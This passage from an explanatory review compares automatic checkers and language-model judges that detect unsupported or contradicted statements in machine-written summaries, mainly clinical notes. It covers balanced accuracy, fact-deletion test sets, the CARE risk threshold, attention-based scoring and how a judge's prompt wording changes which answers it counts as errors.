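ChatGPT's recall on XSum looks impressive, but a checker that flags everything has a recall of 100 per cent. Balanced accuracy takes false alarms into account:

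$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + \text{share of correct summaries accepted}}{2}$$

ChatGPT's balanced accuracy on XSum was between 60 and 69 per cent, depending on the age of the summariser, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Given its overall recall of about 82 per cent, it would have accepted only about 40 to 55 per cent of the correct summaries.

About nine in ten of the summaries in the recall test came from older systems, whose errors were often obvious. When Tang and colleagues compared summarisers of different ages on CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAFactEval's balanced accuracy fell from 80.3 per cent for the oldest systems to 61.6 per cent for BART, PEGASUS and similar models. The ChatGPT results also come from an early version, so they are weak evidence of how current judges perform.

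### The same checkers outside the news

In *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, Ramprasad and colleagues compared four of these checkers with their experts' labels. The table gives the rank correlation between each checker's scores and the share of sentences the experts marked as faulty.

| Checker | News | Bills | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
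| QuestEval | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The PubMed figures probably understate how well the checkers work. The summaries had few errors, so there was little variation for a checker's scores to correlate with. The two doctors also rarely marked the same sentence, so even an excellent checker could not have matched their labels closely.

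The bills are better evidence that checkers built for news lose accuracy elsewhere. The bill summaries had nearly as many errors as the news summaries, yet no correlation exceeded 0.30. Poor agreement between the two lawyers may explain part of the drop.

Checkers did better on real hospital records in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023), which used machine-written summaries of hospital stays by patients with HIV. Annotators labelled diagnoses, drugs and actions in the summaries as "Incorrect", "Missing" or "Not in Notes". Scores from general checkers with no exposure to clinical text correlated well with these labels, but the checkers relied too heavily on how much a summary copied from its source.

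How much a summary copies from its source is a poor guide to its accuracy, because an intrinsic error may reuse the source's words and a correct paraphrase may use different ones. Most of the checkers worked best when the researchers gave them one summary sentence at a time, along with only the relevant parts of the record.

### Deleting facts from a consultation

Natural errors are rare and take experts a long time to label. BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, therefore created unsupported statements by changing the source instead of the summary. They started from the consultations and notes in ACI-Bench:

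1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet splits a note into small facts. "Patient is a 35-year-old male with hypertension" becomes three: the age, the sex and the hypertension.
2. It selects a number of unrelated facts, $N$, to delete.
3. A language model rewrites the conversation so that nobody mentions those facts, while the rest still sounds natural.
4. Medical scribes check the new transcript and correct it where necessary.

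The note stays the same, so if it records knee pain that the patient no longer mentions, that statement is now unsupported and its origin is known. The researchers made 570 transcripts this way, and the scribes had to correct only 428 lines, or 0.75 per transcript.

The method tests only extrinsic errors, because the edited conversation contains nothing about the deleted facts. A careless edit could create a contradiction, for instance by moving the pain to another joint, but the dataset has no systematic examples of reversed negations, wrong sides of the body or drugs attributed to the wrong person. A checker could do well on this dataset and still miss "no allergies" in the note of an allergic patient.

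BN and colleagues measured how closely each checker's output followed $N$. They also tested the checkers on natural errors in notes written by four language models. Scribes had labelled the faulty statements as hallucinations, inferences or misunderstandings, and the researchers added the three together. The last column shows results for the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated. All figures are absolute values of correlations.

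| Checker | Deleted facts | Natural errors | BBC summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| AlignScore, based on entailment | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| FENICE, which splits out claims and tests entailment | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Claude, asked to count unsupported facts | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Claude, comparing two lists of facts | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
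| BioBERT, comparing two lists of facts | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

FENICE had the highest correlation on deleted facts but was nearly useless on natural errors. AlignScore was the best of these checkers on the BBC summaries, but it also did badly on natural clinical errors. A checker's success on artificial errors or on news is therefore weak evidence that it will work on real clinical notes.

The two methods that compared lists of facts held up better. In both, Claude extracts the facts from the transcript and the note. Then either Claude matches the two lists, or BioBERT, a small medical language model, measures how similar each pair of facts is. Any fact in the note without a match counts as unsupported. The researchers were surprised that checking the note's facts against the full transcript worked worse than checking them against the list extracted from it. On natural errors, Claude's correlation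 was 0.16 when it used the transcript and 0.36 when it used the list.

Even 0.37 is a modest correlation, since the checker's count explains about 14 per cent of the variation in the number of errors. Because the labels are pooled, we also can't tell which kinds of error the checkers found. Similarity matching probably misses contradictions, because "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" are very similar. A test that reversed facts in the conversation instead of deleting them would show how often it misses them.

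### A limit on missed errors

A doctor needs a rule for when to act on a checker's score, and *CARE*, a method from Bedi and colleagues, provides one. GPT-5-mini rates each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). CARE flags the sentence if the average is at or below a threshold.

To set the threshold, the researchers use $n$ documents with known errors. They choose the lowest threshold, and so the fewest flags, that satisfies:

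$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 1} \leq \alpha$$

Here $k$ is the number of documents with at least one error that CARE fails to flag, and $\alpha$ is the risk the user will tolerate. With 350 documents and a tolerance of 0.15, $k$ can be at most 51. If new documents come from the same population, the average chance that one contains an unflagged error is at most 15 per cent.

Documents without errors count as successes, so this guarantee does not mean that CARE will find 85 per cent of errors. In the radiology set, 6.6 per cent of sentences were unsupported and a summary had about five sentences. If errors were independent, about 28 per cent of the summaries would contain at least one, so CARE could nearly meet the target by catching the errors in half of those summaries. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the risk may be higher for particular patients or types of document.

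The table shows the results for a tolerance of 15 per cent. The last column is an estimate from the published error rates.

| Summaries | Sentences flagged | Errors caught | Documents with a missed error | Flags that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation notes | 13.7% | 87.5% | 12.2% | 28% |
| Hospital stays | 13.5% | 85.7% | 12.5% | 39% |
| Radiology impressions | 24.4% | 82.9% | 5.7% | 22% |
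| Discharge summaries | 22.6% | 94.9% | 12.8% | 36% |
| Medical research | 7.7% | 86.2% | 6.8% | 49% |

A doctor would review about four flagged sentences in each consultation note, and about one of them would be wrong. This is much less work than rereading the whole note, although frequent false alarms could lead doctors to ignore the flags.

Older checkers can meet the same target only by flagging far more sentences. An entailment model had to flag between 40 and 74 per cent of sentences, and AlignScore between 20 and 77 per cent. A small language model that a hospital could run on its own computers flagged every sentence in both datasets the researchers tested it on.

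The "known" errors came from GPT-5, so the guarantee covers what GPT-5 labels as unsupported. In consultation notes, GPT-5 found only about half of the sentences that clinicians marked as unsupported. GPT-5 and the judge, GPT-5-mini, are also from the same model family and can make the same mistakes. Of 19 clinician-marked errors that GPT-5 missed in those notes, GPT-5-mini gave seven a perfect score for support.

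CARE still did fairly well against the two clinicians whose agreement was discussed earlier, flagging 73 of their 83 marks. These marks cover only 53 different sentences, because the clinicians often marked the same one. CARE missed at least one error in three of the 15 consultation notes according to one clinician, and in four according to the other. Both rates are above the 15 per cent target, but the sample is too small to show that the method fails.

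Some of a checker's apparent false alarms may be real errors, because human labels can also be incomplete. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a GPT-5 judge found possible errors in 389 sections of medical text where the annotators had not agreed there was an error. Reviewers then checked these along with 445 other doubtful sections and confirmed errors in most of the combined set. That set included 35 sections with a deliberately inserted error that both the annotators and the judge had missed.

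Flags help patients only if doctors act on them. In a preliminary trial of CARE, three clinicians edited summaries and changed flagged and unflagged errors at similar rates. Their main task was to find omissions, so the trial was not a fair test of the error flags. CARE's flags also do not indicate which kind of error the doctor should look for.

### Using the summariser's own attention

The method of Yan and colleagues, ClinTrace, needs no second model. As a language model writes each word, it gives every part of the source an attention weight, which controls how much that part influences the next word. ClinTrace averages these weights across the model's layers and adds them up for each source sentence $S_j$. The score for word $t$ is the largest of these sums:

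$$c_t = \max_j \sum_{i \in S_j} \bar{a}_t(i)$$

Here $\bar{a}_t(i)$ is the average attention to source token $i$. ClinTrace then combines the word scores into a score for the whole summary sentence. A low score means the model spread its attention across the source instead of concentrating it on one passage.

Yan and colleagues tested whether attention could identify unfaithful sentences in summaries of radiology findings and online consultations. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen faithful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This was 0.77 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, a model with medical training, but only 0.59 for the general-purpose Qwen3. Measuring how similar each summary sentence was to the source gave 0.76 and 0.70, respectively, so attention's only real advantage was that it requires almost no extra computation.

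HuatuoGPT wrote 3,000 sentences, of which 1,150 were unfaithful. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20 per cent, or 600 sentences, raised the faithful share of the rest from 61.7 to 72.6 per cent. About 490 of the withheld sentences (82 per cent) were therefore unfaithful, but about 660 unfaithful sentences remained in the text. Even with perfect scores, withholding 20 per cent could have removed only 600 of the 1,150.

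These labels came from Claude Opus 4.6 and did not separate contradictions from additions. Attention should be better at finding additions than contradictions, since the model has no source passage to draw on when it invents a statement. When it contradicts the source, for example by writing "new right pleural effusion", it may attend closely to the right sentence and still misreport it.

### Judges that answer a different question

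A judge's results depend on what its instructions count as an error. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared two criteria using 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. Each question had a short reference answer $R$. For a claim $c$ in the model's answer, the criteria are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Unfaithful:} &\quad R \not\models c \\
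\text{Factually wrong:} &\quad R \models \neg c \ \text{ or } \ c \text{ is specific, checkable and false}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the question is what colour the sky is on a clear day, and the reference is "Blue". The answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" fails the faithfulness criterion because cerulean does not appear in the reference. Valjakka and colleagues' human annotators accepted the answer because the addition is true.

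Judges prompted to look for unsupported claims rejected many such answers. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of Mistral's 300 answers and missed no errors. When the researchers added to the prompt that absence from the reference is not a contradiction, its false alarms fell to 40, but it missed 17 errors. Claude Opus 4.7's false alarms fell only from 28 to 24, apparently because it had already applied the original instruction less strictly.

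A strict entailment model had the same problem, and it had no instructions that could be changed. Across all 900 answers, it raised 468 false alarms and missed only six errors. To confirm the cause, the researchers removed the extra details from answers and ran GPT-5-mini on them again with the faithfulness instructions. Its false alarm rate fell from 52.9 to 23.2 per cent.

These false alarms are mistakes only if the goal is to measure factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues note that faithfulness is often the right goal for summaries, so their study does not show that a strict judge is wrong about clinical notes. It does show that the wording strongly affects the results. *Beyond Literal Summarization* also found this effect, with very different error rates for the same notes under a strict judge and one that allowed clinical inference.

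In medicine, the opposite mistake, missing invented details, is more dangerous. A judge looking for factual errors would tend to catch contradictions but miss these details, because it can flag an addition only if it can establish that the addition is false, and it rarely can for a statement about one patient.

Separate labels for the two kinds avoid this problem. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), a judge running on Google's Gemma 4 labels each claim as supported by the discharge notes, contradicted by them or not in them. On these checks, it agreed with human annotators more than they agreed with each other. Of the clinical checkers described here, it comes closest to reporting the two kinds of error separately, but an overall agreement score could still hide poor performance on one kind.
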